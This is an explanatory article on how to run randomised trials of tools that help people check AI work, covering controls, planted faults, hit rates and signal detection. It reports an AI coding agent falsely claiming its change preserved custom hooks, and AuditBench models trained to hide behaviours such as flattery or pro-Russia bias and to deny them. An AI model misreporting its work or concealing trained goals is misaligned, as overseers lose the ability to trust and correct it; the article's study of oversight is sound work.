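# Randomised trials of tools that help people oversee AI systems: design and outcome measures

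## What does a trial of an oversight tool test?

An oversight tool is anything that helps people check the work of an AI system, whether or not the tool itself uses AI. The people who do the checking are called reviewers, such as programmers who read AI-written code, raters who judge whether a chatbot's answers are true, and auditors who examine a whole model. In a randomised trial of an oversight tool, researchers randomly assign reviewers to work with or without the tool, then compare how well the two groups check.

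*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems, but the requirement does not ensure that people do it well. According to research summarised in In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, people have trouble telling accurate AI outputs from inaccurate ones and sometimes introduce errors into correct outputs. Oversight tools are meant to help people oversee AI systems better, but any of them could fail to do so.

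### One reviewer, four tools

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers who oversee AI coding agents. Their accounts give a fair idea of how a developer decides whether to approve or reject an agent's changes to a piece of software. She reads the diff, which lists the lines added and removed, file by file. She glances at the agent's log, if she looks at it at all. When she finds a mistake, she asks the agent for a fix and then has to read everything again, because the fix may have altered code elsewhere. If she is short of time, she may take passing tests as proof that the code is correct.

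*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a change that a reviewer could well be asked to check. The change is to cattrs, a Python library that converts dictionaries into typed objects. Programmers can register a hook, which is their own function for the library to call whenever it builds objects of a given type. An AI agent was asked to add a mode that keeps the valid fields of a dictionary when other fields fail to convert. The reviewer should catch that the new code skips a registered hook, even though the output looks like any other valid conversion.

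A critique is a written comment on suspected faults, usually attached to the lines in question. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to write critiques. In one of their examples, a function had to refuse access to files outside a certain directory, and it tried to do this by checking how the file's path began. CriticGPT wrote that a user could get round the check with a symbolic link or a similarly named directory, and it recommended a safer method. For the cattrs change, a good critique would identify the skipped hook, leaving the reviewer to confirm or reject the claim.

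Retrieved evidence is material relevant to the case that doesn't include a verdict on it. Here it might be the documentation page on hooks, along with the older function that does call them. She doesn't have to search for this material, but she draws the conclusion herself.

A risk flag marks what a reviewer should check closely but does not identify what is wrong. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment, used a very simple flag, a header labelling a segment of code as AI-generated. Some participants saw the segment with the header and others saw it without. Flags can also sort actions for review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and sending irreversible or unfamiliar ones to a person.

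A log summary condenses the record of the agent's messages, its commands, and the errors and test results that came back. Mitchell and colleagues describe such records as dense, long and produced faster than people can review them. In the cattrs log, the agent claims that its approach "preserves custom hook behavior". A summary that included this claim would give the reviewer something to test. In the review that Luo and colleagues recorded, the reviewer tested it with a hook that always returns the value 999, and got back 1. That reviewer was an AI agent, as were all the reviewers in their experiments, so their figures are no evidence about people, but they do suggest that presentation matters. The reviewers recovered 23.03% of reference comments without the log, 25.87% with the full log, and 30.35% with a map of the log that linked to the evidence. Agents can misreport their own behaviour,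 and a summary built on their messages, unlike the diff, may repeat the misreport.

### Why the tool's accuracy does not settle its value

Suppose a critique tool finds 80% of the faults in a benchmark. That figure measures the tool alone, but a reviewer makes the decisions. She may ignore the tool, follow it when it is wrong, or stop checking anything it does not flag.

The first two possibilities both occurred in an experiment reported in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). Online raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, and different groups saw different parts of one AI fact-checker's output. The analysis covered cases on which the fact-checker had low confidence. Raters who saw only its search results did no better than unassisted raters when its verdict was right and no worse when it was wrong, so they may have ignored the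 results. Raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were more accurate than unassisted raters when the verdict was right (86% against 71.3%), but significantly less accurate when it was wrong. This is overreliance, in which a reviewer follows the tool into an error they would have avoided alone. Raters who saw search results and selected quotations, with no reasoning or verdict, also did better than unassisted raters when the fact-checker was right (79.3% against 71.3%), and did about as well when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%, a difference within the noise). The fact-checker was equally accurate for every group, so the differences between the assisted groups came from which parts of its output they saw.

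In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) found that developers who were given an AI's review did not look elsewhere for faults. They planted faults in small programs and had 29 developers review them, sometimes from scratch and sometimes starting from a review written by GPT-4. The AI's reviews contained 42% of the planted faults on average, and developers working from scratch found a median of 50%. If the assisted developers had found the AI's faults as well as those they would have found from scratch, and the two sets overlapped only by chance, they would have found about 71% (a rough figure, since it mixes a mean with a median). They found a median of 50%. They kept most of the AI's comments and added several of their own, but found almost no planted faults that the AI's review had not listed.

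In a third condition, the researchers gave developers a review that listed every planted fault, and the developers usually reported all of them. So accuracy does matter, and a tool that missed nothing would be worth having even if reviewers only passed its findings along. But existing tools are imperfect, and nobody can work out how well a person will do with one from how the person and the tool each do alone, so a trial has to measure the combination directly. A meta-analysis of 106 studies, which *READY or Not* (2026) cites, found that on average people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone.

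### Random assignment and the average effect

Comparing a team's reviews before and after a tool arrives doesn't isolate the tool's effect, because reviewers' behaviour changes anyway. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents, and found that they approved more in their later reviews, while the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. If a tool had been introduced halfway through, a before-and-after comparison would have counted these changes as its effects. Comparing reviewers who ask for a tool with those who don't is no better, since those who ask may be more skilled or more overworked.

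Random assignment deals with both problems. Researchers list the units, which may be reviewers, cases, teams or periods, and randomly assign each one to a group with access to the tool or a control group without it. Access means being offered the tool, whether or not the reviewer uses it. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned pilot in which 50 students will each write and lock a first review of a manuscript before learning whether they are in the group with AI feedback or the group with human review, 25 in each. Hiding the assignment sequence until then stops anyone from steering the stronger students into one group.

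Potential outcomes are the easiest way to explain what the comparison estimates. A reviewer's detection rate is the share of faults she finds. Each reviewer has two potential detection rates, the one she would have with access to the tool, $Y_i(1)$, and the one she would have without it, $Y_i(0)$. The figures below are invented.

| Reviewer | Without the tool | With the tool | Effect (points) | Assigned to | What the trial observes |
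|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 60% | +20 | Tool | 60% |
| B | 70% | 65% | −5 | Control | 70% |
| C | 50% | 70% | +20 | Control | 50% |
| D | 60% | 65% | +5 | Tool | 65% |
| Average | 55% | 65% | +10 | | |

The average effect is the mean of the individual effects,

$$\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)\right],$$

which comes to 10 points. No trial could fill in the whole table, because each reviewer either has the tool on those cases or doesn't. The trial yields the last column, and the researchers subtract the control group's mean from the tool group's: 62.5% minus 60%, or 2.5 points.

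That is well short of 10, but the shortfall is due to chance, not bias. There are six ways to pick two reviewers out of four, and they give estimates of 0, 2.5, 7.5, 12.5, 17.5 and 20 points, whose mean is exactly 10. With more reviewers, the estimates cluster more closely around the true effect. When reviewers volunteer for the tool, the estimates need not average out to the true effect. If B and D, the two best unaided reviewers, are always the ones who ask for it, the estimate is 20 points every time.

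B does worse with the tool. The average effect doesn't show this, and the trial can't identify her because it never measures her results both with and without the tool. Tufano and colleagues partly addressed this problem by asking each developer to review three different programs, one under each condition. However, that design can introduce carryover, where earlier access to the tool affects later decisions.

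The table also assumes no interference. It gives each reviewer just two potential outcomes, so her result can depend only on her own assignment. Without this assumption, C might have a different detection rate under each of the 16 ways to assign access among four reviewers. The assumption is doubtful because reviewers work together. Code review, as *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) points out, also transfers knowledge and helps a team coordinate. Spillover may occur when a reviewer without the tool learns from a colleague who has it what kinds of fault it finds, or takes over cases that the colleague no longer has time for.

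The two columns of outcomes also make sense only if the tool stays the same throughout the trial, which is harder to guarantee with AI than with a pill. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running trials with language models, and they list mid-study model updates among the threats to such trials. If the provider replaces the model in week three, the trial estimates the effect of a mixture of the old tool and the new.

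### Three questions a trial may answer

Medicine has long distinguished three questions that people tend to conflate when they ask whether something works. *Can it work?* (Haynes, 1999) takes them from the epidemiologist Archie Cochrane. Efficacy is whether a treatment does more good than harm under ideal circumstances, effectiveness is whether it does so in usual practice, and efficiency weighs its effect against the resources it consumes. The first two apply directly to oversight tools, but the third needs to be broadened.

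Some trials test whether a tool can help under good conditions, as the experiments of Jain and colleagues and of Tufano and colleagues did. The right answers were known, the tool's output was on the screen, and the programs in the code-review study were at most 528 lines long and chosen so that any experienced developer could follow them. A tool that doesn't help reviewers under these conditions is unlikely to help them under harder ones, but success shows only that the tool can help.

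Whether offering the tool helps in ordinary work is a separate question, because ordinary reviewers have queues and deadlines, and some will never open it. A trial of this compares everyone offered the tool, including those who never use it, with everyone not offered it. Such a trial needs real work and a real measure of how well reviewers check it, and it is easy to get one without the other. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a field experiment at WirelessCar Sweden in which developers tried two versions of a review assistant in real-world settings. The main result was that developers generally preferred the version with an AI-written review upfront, which is useful to know but does not measure how many faults they caught.

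An organisation also has to decide whether to give everyone the tool. That decision depends on the full-access effect, which is the difference in outcomes between everyone having the tool throughout and nobody ever having it. A trial that gives the tool to half a team may not reveal this effect, because the unequipped half might still search the places that the tool's output leaves out. If they had the tool too, perhaps nobody would search there. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers who started from GPT-4's review commented on 371 distinct lines of code in total, while those who worked from scratch commented on 484, across the same programs and the same number of reviews. Even with a good estimate of the full-access effect, the organisation still has to weigh the faults caught against the cost of the tool and any other oversight work the reviewers gave up.

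### Checking a task and doing one

Most randomised trials of AI assistance do not test oversight. Human uplift studies, as Paskov and colleagues use the term, measure how much access to AI changes people's performance on a task. Their interviewees discussed 16 such studies in fields including biology, software engineering, cybersecurity and medicine, and all but one were randomised trials. Their methods and their difficulties with control groups and interference overlap heavily with those of oversight tool trials.

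In an uplift study, researchers grade something the participant produces, such as a program or a laboratory procedure. In a trial of an oversight tool, they grade the participant's judgement of something an AI has already produced. They therefore need to know, independently of any participant, which cases contain faults. They also need to include sound cases, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every fault. Speed is harder to interpret in an oversight trial, because a quicker review may just be a less careful one, whereas finishing an uplift task sooner at the same quality is clearly an improvement.

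Studies of uplift and trials of oversight tools can use the same setting. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent whose code sometimes contained silent defects. They were often highly confident while missing these defects. Researchers measuring uplift would grade the final programs, while researchers testing an oversight tool would compare how many participants noticed the defects with and without the tool.

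## What should the tool be compared with, and on which cases?

Reviewers in the control group may see only the case, keep their usual search engine and test suite, or get a screen that looks like the tool's but shows no useful information. The same tool can look valuable against one of these control groups and worthless against another. The choice of cases matters as much, because a tool's benefit depends on which faults the cases contain and how often they occur.

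### What the control group gets

If the control group gets only the case, the trial measures the tool's full effect on a reviewer who has no other tools. That suits a first test of whether the tool can help at all, but most reviewers do have other tools. A developer with a diff to approve can run the tests, search the web or paste the code into a chatbot. If a new critique tool finds only the faults that the chatbot would have found, the tool will still appear to help when the control group has no chatbot. Letting the control group keep their usual tools measures what the new one adds, which is what an organisation needs to know when deciding whether to buy it.

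Interviews by Paskov and colleagues suggest that it is hard to decide what counts as usual. RAND, a research organisation, published their study as a working paper, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, in March 2026. They approached 53 people with experience of such trials, partly through referrals from earlier interviewees, and spoke to 16 of them in July and August 2025. Two researchers coded each transcript for recurring themes. The study is good evidence that certain problems arise but weak evidence of how common they are, because 14 of the 16 interviewees worked at institutions in the United States and only one worked for an AI company.

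Some interviewees' control groups had basic internet search, while others had different software or access to human experts. One interviewee pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so any estimate of Copilot's effect is relative to some earlier technology. The interviewees wanted researchers to name the tool or workflow that the new tool replaces, and to agree on standard sets of control tools for common settings. Otherwise, two trials of the same tool may get different results only because their control groups had different software.

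A tool also changes what the screen looks like and what reviewers expect of themselves. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, advises giving the control group a placeholder interface with the same layout and the AI features switched off, so that the comparison isolates the effect of the information in the tool's output. Expectations alone can affect performance. In the experiment reported in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), participants did better and responded faster with a fake AI system, even when the researchers had told them to expect it to perform poorly.

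But uninformative content is hard to write. Flags placed at random would direct reviewers to correct code, which could make the control group perform worse than it would with no aid and make the tool look better than it is. A panel listing the file's name and length would be safer. Presenting the panel as an AI review would deceive participants, and in that case *Principles and Guidelines* calls for an ethics board's approval and a debriefing afterwards.

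If a tool makes reviews longer, the trial should include a control group that gets the extra time without the tool. Suppose reviewers with a critique spend 40 minutes on a case and reviewers without one spend 30. Some of the gain may come from the extra ten minutes. Researchers could adjust for time in the analysis, but unassisted reviewers who choose to spend 40 minutes may be unusually conscientious or stuck on a hard case. Randomly assigning some unassisted reviewers to a 40-minute review avoids this problem and also shows whether the organisation would do better to skip the tool and pay for longer reviews. A fixed deadline is simpler. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the evidence and AI explanations disappeared when time ran out, and participants had to decide. This gives both groups the same time limit, but may disadvantage the group with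 more to read.

### The tool-alone baseline

Suppose a set of cases contains 100 faults. Reviewers alone catch 60, the tool's own verdicts catch 80, and reviewers with the tool catch 76. The reviewers catch 16 more faults with the tool than without it, but four fewer than the tool catches alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) calls an improvement on the person alone "human augmentation", and uses "human–AI synergy" only for a combination that beats both the person and the AI.

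Reviewers could arrive at 76 by accepting 72 of the tool's 80 correct flags, dismissing the other eight as false alarms, and finding four of the 20 faults that the tool missed. Unaided, they find 60% of faults, so they would have found about 12 of those 20 if the tool's misses were no harder to find than the rest. That would have brought the total to 84, more than the 80 that the tool flags. To tell whether reviewers missed faults by dismissing correct flags or by searching too little themselves, the trial has to record which faults the tool flagged and what the reviewer did about each fault.

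In experiments with generative AI, people working with AI also do worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on many kinds of task. People with AI outscored people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the two alone. Only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison, and individual results varied widely. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage.

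Researchers can measure the tool-alone baseline without participants by running the tool on the same cases, but they need a rule for turning its output into a verdict. Jain and colleagues sampled their fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict among the valid samples, which was right 87.7% of the time. For the human baseline, researchers must decide whether to score raters individually or together. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of the roughly five who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. A log summary has no verdict to score, although researchers could ask a model to judge the case from the summary.

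The comparison should also count false alarms, because a reviewer who wrongly dismisses four real faults but clears away dozens of false alarms may be well worth having. Even if the tool scores better, an organisation may still have reason to keep its reviewers, since the law may require a person and someone has to notice if the tool gets worse. Jain and colleagues divided the work by accepting the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and using the majority vote of unassisted raters otherwise, which raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. Any trial that already has verdicts from both the AI and unassisted raters can calculate this comparison at no extra cost, though it should set the threshold using separate cases.

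### Separating a tool's components

Many tools combine several components. A critique tool may mark a line, explain what is wrong with it and link to the documentation, and a trial of the whole tool can't show which component caused any effect. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) added components one at a time, giving one group no AI, another the AI's recommendations, and a third the recommendations with explanations. The difference in results between the last two groups is the effect of explanations on people who already have the recommendations.

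A factorial design crosses the components, so that some reviewers get each combination. These detection rates are invented:

| | No documentation | Documentation |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 60% | 64% |
| Critique | 70% | 80% |

The critique adds 10 points without documentation and 16 points with it. Its main effect is the average, 13 points. The interaction is the difference, 6 points, which could arise if reviewers used the documentation to check the critique's claims. Every reviewer contributes to the estimates of both main effects, so the researchers can test two components with about as many people as they would need for one.

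Interactions are expensive, however. With $N$ reviewers split evenly among the four combinations, and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ within each,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{main effect})=\frac{4\sigma^2}{N},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\text{interaction})=\frac{16\sigma^2}{N}.$$

Detecting an interaction therefore takes four times as many reviewers as detecting a main effect of the same size, and *Principles and Guidelines* gives the same figure. Interactions are often smaller than main effects, so detecting them often takes even more reviewers. In the example, detecting the 6-point interaction would take about 19 times as many reviewers as detecting the 13-point main effect.

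Some combinations of components are impossible or not worth the money. An explanation of a verdict reveals the verdict, so no group can see the explanation alone. The fact-checker that Jain and colleagues built had five components: search results, selected evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. Testing every combination would have taken 32 groups, but they tested ten versions, each with its own raters.

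Researchers can also deliberately vary whether the tool is correct. *Enhancing Understanding* varied the type of explanation between participants and showed every participant both correct and incorrect AI verdicts, some with high certainty and some with low. Including incorrect verdicts by design guarantees enough of them to measure overreliance. But if half of a good tool's verdicts are wrong in the trial, participants see a far less accurate tool than the real one and may learn to distrust it.

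### Cases with a known right answer

Planted faults give researchers the most control, because they know what they planted and where. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to edit subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. To check that the editing did not give the bugs away, they also trained models to tell edited code from untouched code, and found that small models struggled. However, planted faults include only those that people think of planting, and these bugs were, on average, harder to spot and more severe than naturally occurring ones. The code may also contain faults that nobody planted, and a reviewer who reports one could be marked down for a false alarm.

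A tool may have an unfair advantage on planted faults if its makers built it to find that kind. Most of CriticGPT's training data came from the same planting procedure as one of its two test sets. The test could also be biased against the tool, because the contractors who planted the bugs had access to an AI critic and were told to plant bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. This selects for bugs that are hard for AI critics to detect. The comparison would be fairer if someone who had never seen the tool planted the faults, working from a record of real failures.

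Naturally occurring faults avoid the artificiality of inserted ones. McAleese and colleagues also tested on bugs that raters had caught during ordinary work on ChatGPT. But such a collection leaves out the faults that everyone misses, which are the ones reviewers most need help with.

Experts can avoid this problem by labelling a sample of ordinary cases, faulty or not. Jain and colleagues had high-quality raters label 1,918 sentences from realistic Gemini responses. They chose sentences over whole responses because good labels were easier to get. But experts make mistakes. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect reviewer scores 95%, and a tool that is more accurate than the experts is marked wrong when it corrects their mistakes. The experts should also work without the tool, or its errors may affect their labels.

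For auditors, each case is a whole model, which researchers can train to have a hidden behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. Using every combination produced 56 models.

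Models deliberately trained to behave badly may be too easy to audit. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 specially trained models with their originals and found that the changes in internal activity revealed what the training had been about. Ordinary training on varied data would leave much weaker traces, so a tool that reads a model's internals may do better in a trial that uses specially trained models than it would on a model whose bad behaviour arose by accident.

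The way a model was trained can also determine which tools seem to work. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor, so their figures are not evidence about people. With the best tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 86.6% of investigations when models had learned it from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. No tool raised the agent's success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points when models had learned the behaviour from conversations and received the stronger training.

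The researchers had also refined their tools on 12 of the 56 models, and one of their showcase successes came from this group. An interpretability tool raised the number of runs in which the agent detected a bias against AI regulation from 1 to 8 out of 16. Human audits also yield very little data per model, because an auditor who has learned what is wrong with a model can't audit it again.

### How many cases should be faulty

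Suppose a tool flags 80% of faulty cases and 5% of sound ones. If $p$ is the share of cases that are faulty, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{0.80\,p}{0.80\,p+0.05\,(1-p)}.$$

For 10,000 cases, that gives:

| Faulty cases | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |

The tool is the same in every row. A reviewer in a trial where half the cases are faulty can accept every flag and nearly always be right. If she keeps doing this in a job where 1% of cases are faulty, six out of seven flags she accepts will be false alarms. If she starts dismissing flags, she may dismiss the real ones too.

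A reviewer who wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible should report a fault only if what she sees is more than $(1-p)/p$ times as likely in a faulty case as in a sound one, where $p$ is the share of cases that are faulty. That threshold is 1 when half the cases are faulty and 99 when 1% are, so even an ideal reviewer will miss a larger share of faults when they are rare. If a missed fault is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold at 1% falls only to 9.9. A human reviewer also has less reason to keep searching when the last hundred searches found nothing. So a trial with many faults probably overstates the share that reviewers catch at work, with or without the tool. It could understate the tool's benefit if flags help keep reviewers alert when faults are rare, or overstate it if flags are then wrong so often that reviewers ignore them.

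Matching the real frequency of errors is often impractical. In one experiment by Jain and colleagues, each participant rated 42 sentences. If 1% of the sentences had been inaccurate, about two-thirds of participants would have seen none. Researchers who need a higher frequency can randomly assign reviewers to two frequencies, say 5% and 30%, and see whether the tool's effect differs between them.

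### Who does the reviewing

Crowd workers are cheap and quick to recruit. Jain and colleagues used Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and screened for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. Specialists cost more, and one interviewee in the RAND study recruited law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. Experienced people can still lack the knowledge a task needs. The contractors in the CriticGPT study had a median of five years' experience with Python but sometimes did not know the library that the code used.

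The choice of reviewers can bias a result in a direction that is hard to predict. An unskilled reviewer has more room to improve, but is less able to tell when the tool is wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did, though they call that analysis exploratory, and studies that use crowd workers may differ in other ways. Researchers should at least check that recruits can do the job. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024), which had people check claims about non-disclosure agreements, included a small experiment to confirm that recruits could do so unaided. *Principles and Guidelines* also recommends measuring participants' experience with AI before assigning them to groups, and balancing the groups on it.

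Recruits also have less at stake than working auditors. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility* points out that people may be more cautious in real decisions than in a questionnaire, or may not act at all. Researchers can pay for performance, but how they pay affects how participants behave. A bonus for every fault reported encourages false alarms, and a flat fee per case encourages haste. A better scheme would penalise misses and false alarms in the same proportion as the organisation would. According to Paskov and colleagues, incentives can also tempt people in the control group to use prohibited AI tools.

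### Blinding and version changes

Patients in a drug trial need not know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, but a reviewer can see whether there is a critique on her screen. The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that blinding participants is often infeasible, so measured effects may partly reflect people's expectations of AI. To learn whether the critiques themselves are informative, researchers have to remove the effect of expectations, and a placeholder screen does so only if reviewers expect as much from it as from a critique. But researchers may want to leave expectations in if they are trying to predict what will happen when an organisation introduces the tool, because its staff will have them too.

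The people who grade the reviewers' work can be blind even when the reviewers are not. McAleese and colleagues hid the source of each critique from the contractors who rated it, and let nobody rate their own. Graders may still recognise an AI's phrasing when reviewers paste it into their reports. A computer can avoid this problem by doing the scoring if the outcome is whether a reviewer marked the right line.

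Paskov and colleagues rated version changes as specific to language models, but not problems with controls or expectations. While planning an experiment, one interviewee noticed that a model had started refusing many more requests, although its name hadn't changed, and the earlier version was no longer available. An update that reaches everyone at once at least keeps the comparison between groups fair, but one that reaches some participants before others leaves people in the same group using different tools and may bias the comparison. The interviewees wanted providers to guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study and to label each version clearly.

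When the cases are fixed in advance, researchers can run the tool once on each case, save the output and show every reviewer the saved copy. This doesn't work for a tool that reviewers converse with, and it doesn't keep the other AI systems in a trial constant. McAleese and colleagues twice updated the critic that their contractors used while planting bugs, so bugs planted at different stages had to get past different versions of it.

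## How do we know whether reviewers oversee better?

In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 cases, 100 are faulty. Reviewers without a critique tool flag 60 of the faulty cases and 90 of the sound ones as faulty. Reviewers with the tool flag 75 of the faulty cases and 198 of the sound ones. Whether the tool's users oversee better depends on how the researchers weigh the 15 extra faults caught against the 108 extra false alarms.

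### Hits, false alarms and what they cost

The hit rate is the share of faulty cases that reviewers report, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that they report:

$$H=\frac{\text{faulty cases reported}}{\text{all faulty cases}},\qquad F=\frac{\text{sound cases reported}}{\text{all sound cases}}.$$

Here $H$ rises from 60% to 75% and $F$ from 10% to 22%. Accuracy, the share of all cases judged correctly, falls from 87% to 77.7%. If half the cases had been faulty, accuracy would have risen from 75% to 76.5% with the same values of $H$ and $F$. When a trial reports only accuracy, its result therefore depends partly on the share of cases that were faulty.

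Researchers also have to decide what counts as a hit. A reviewer who rejects a faulty code change because she dislikes the variable names has correctly flagged the case without finding the fault. If the trial is about finding faults, she should have to mark the faulty line or describe the problem. Researchers then count false alarms per case, since there is no fixed number of places where she could have raised one.

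Some faults matter more than others. A severity-weighted loss adds up the harm from the misses and the cost of the false alarms:

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{i\in M}s_i+kA\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of cases, $M$ is the set of missed faults, $s_i$ is the harm done by missing fault $i$, $A$ is the number of false alarms and $k$ is the cost of each. Suppose every miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm. With $k=1$, the loss falls from 0.49 to 0.448 per case, so the tool helps. If a miss costs only five times as much, the loss rises from 0.29 to 0.323. The break-even point is 7.2, because the tool prevents 15 misses at the price of 108 extra false alarms. The people who will bear these costs should set the weights before anyone sees the results.

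An average loss can hide a rare disaster. *READY or Not*, a framework for deciding when an AI agent is fit for use, allows for a separate limit on a measure of the worst outcomes, such as the mean loss among the worst few per cent of cases. Most trials contain too few severe faults to estimate such a measure well, but their reports can at least list every severe fault that reviewers missed.

Time per case is total reviewing time divided by the number of cases. If $T$ is this time in minutes and $p$ is the share of cases that are faulty, reviewers catch $60pH/T$ faults an hour. Suppose that in the invented trial a review takes 30 minutes without the tool and 40 with it. Reviewers then catch 12 faults per 100 hours without the tool and 11.25 with it, even though the tool raises their hit rate. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends logging active and idle time separately, because time when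 a case is left open over lunch could otherwise be mistaken for careful reviewing.

Researchers can also ask the reviewer how likely each case is to be faulty. She is well calibrated if about 80% of the cases she rates at 80% turn out to be faulty. To measure this, researchers sort her answers into bands and compute

$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\left|\bar q_b-\bar y_b\right|,$$

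where band $b$ holds $n_b$ answers, $\bar q_b$ is the mean probability she stated and $\bar y_b$ is the share that were faulty. Unfortunately, a reviewer who answers "10%" every time, when 10% of cases are faulty, has a calibration error of zero and is no use to anyone. The Brier score, which is the mean of $(q_i-y_i)^2$ with $y_i$ equal to 1 for a faulty case and 0 for a sound one, gives her 0.09, whereas a reviewer who was always certain and always right would score 0. Whoever acts on the answers needs confidence that separates the right ones from the wrong ones. In a mathematical model of AI advisers, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows that a less accurate adviser can lead to better decisions than a more accurate one if its confidence does this better.

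### Better discrimination or greater suspicion

Reviewers can raise their hit rate by reporting more cases, without getting better at telling faulty cases from sound ones. Signal detection theory separates this ability from the tendency to report. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed the theory as a way to think about how people spot inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

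The theory treats each case as giving the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Faulty cases give more on average, but the two distributions overlap, and she reports a case when the evidence passes her threshold. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the two distributions in units of their spread. The criterion, $c$, is where her threshold sits relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the usual estimators:

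$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\left[z(H)+z(F)\right],$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A positive $c$ means that the reviewer is slow to report.

For the invented trial, $d'$ is $0.253+1.282\approx1.53$ without the tool and $0.674+0.772\approx1.45$ with it. The criterion falls from 0.51 to 0.05. Reviewers with the tool are much more willing to report a fault and, if anything, slightly worse at telling faulty cases from sound ones. If the unassisted reviewers had kept their $d'$ of 1.53 but lowered their threshold until they also reported 22% of sound cases, they would have caught about 78% of the faults. The organisation might have done as well by telling its reviewers to report anything doubtful.

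Even the small fall in $d'$ may come from averaging, because I computed it from average rates. Suppose half the reviewers ignore the tool and the other half become more suspicious, but each reviewer's $d'$ stays at 1.53. If the suspicious half now report 34% of sound cases, they catch 87% of faults. The whole group then catches about 73% of faults and reports about 22% of sound cases, which gives a $d'$ of 1.40, although nobody discriminates worse. Researchers should estimate $d'$ for each reviewer, or fit a model that lets reviewers have different thresholds.

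A reviewer who catches every fault has an infinite $d'$, which is more likely when each reviewer sees few cases. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of cases, and to do the same for false alarms. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used this correction in a study where people guessed whether their teammates were AI. It turns five hits out of five into 92%, and 50 out of 50 into 99%. Reviewers in both groups therefore need the same number of cases, or the correction itself will create a difference between them.

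That study left "Not sure" answers out of its calculation of $d'$, whereas Jain and colleagues counted "Can't confidently assess" as an error. Leaving such answers out is risky in a trial because, if the tool makes reviewers willing to judge hard cases, the tool group's score will include hard cases that the control group's score omits.

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) measured both how well analysts distinguished AI-generated images from real ones ($d'$) and how readily they answered "AI" (the criterion). The training showed them 50 AI-generated images and only seven real ones, so they might have just learned to call everything AI-generated. After training, $d'$ rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), while the criterion moved only 0.12 towards answering "AI" (p = 0.230). Most of the improvement therefore looks like better discrimination.

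Reviewers' ability to detect faults can be fully separated from their tendency to report them only if the evidence from faulty and sound cases is normally distributed with equal spread. Researchers can use confidence ratings to compute hit and false-alarm rates at several thresholds and check whether these rates lie on the curve that the theory predicts.

### Following the tool when it is right

Overreliance is when the tool leads a reviewer into an error she would have avoided alone. Underreliance is when she is wrong, the tool is right, and she keeps her own answer. Many researchers use looser definitions. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten counted any acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, even when the person had been wrong to begin with.

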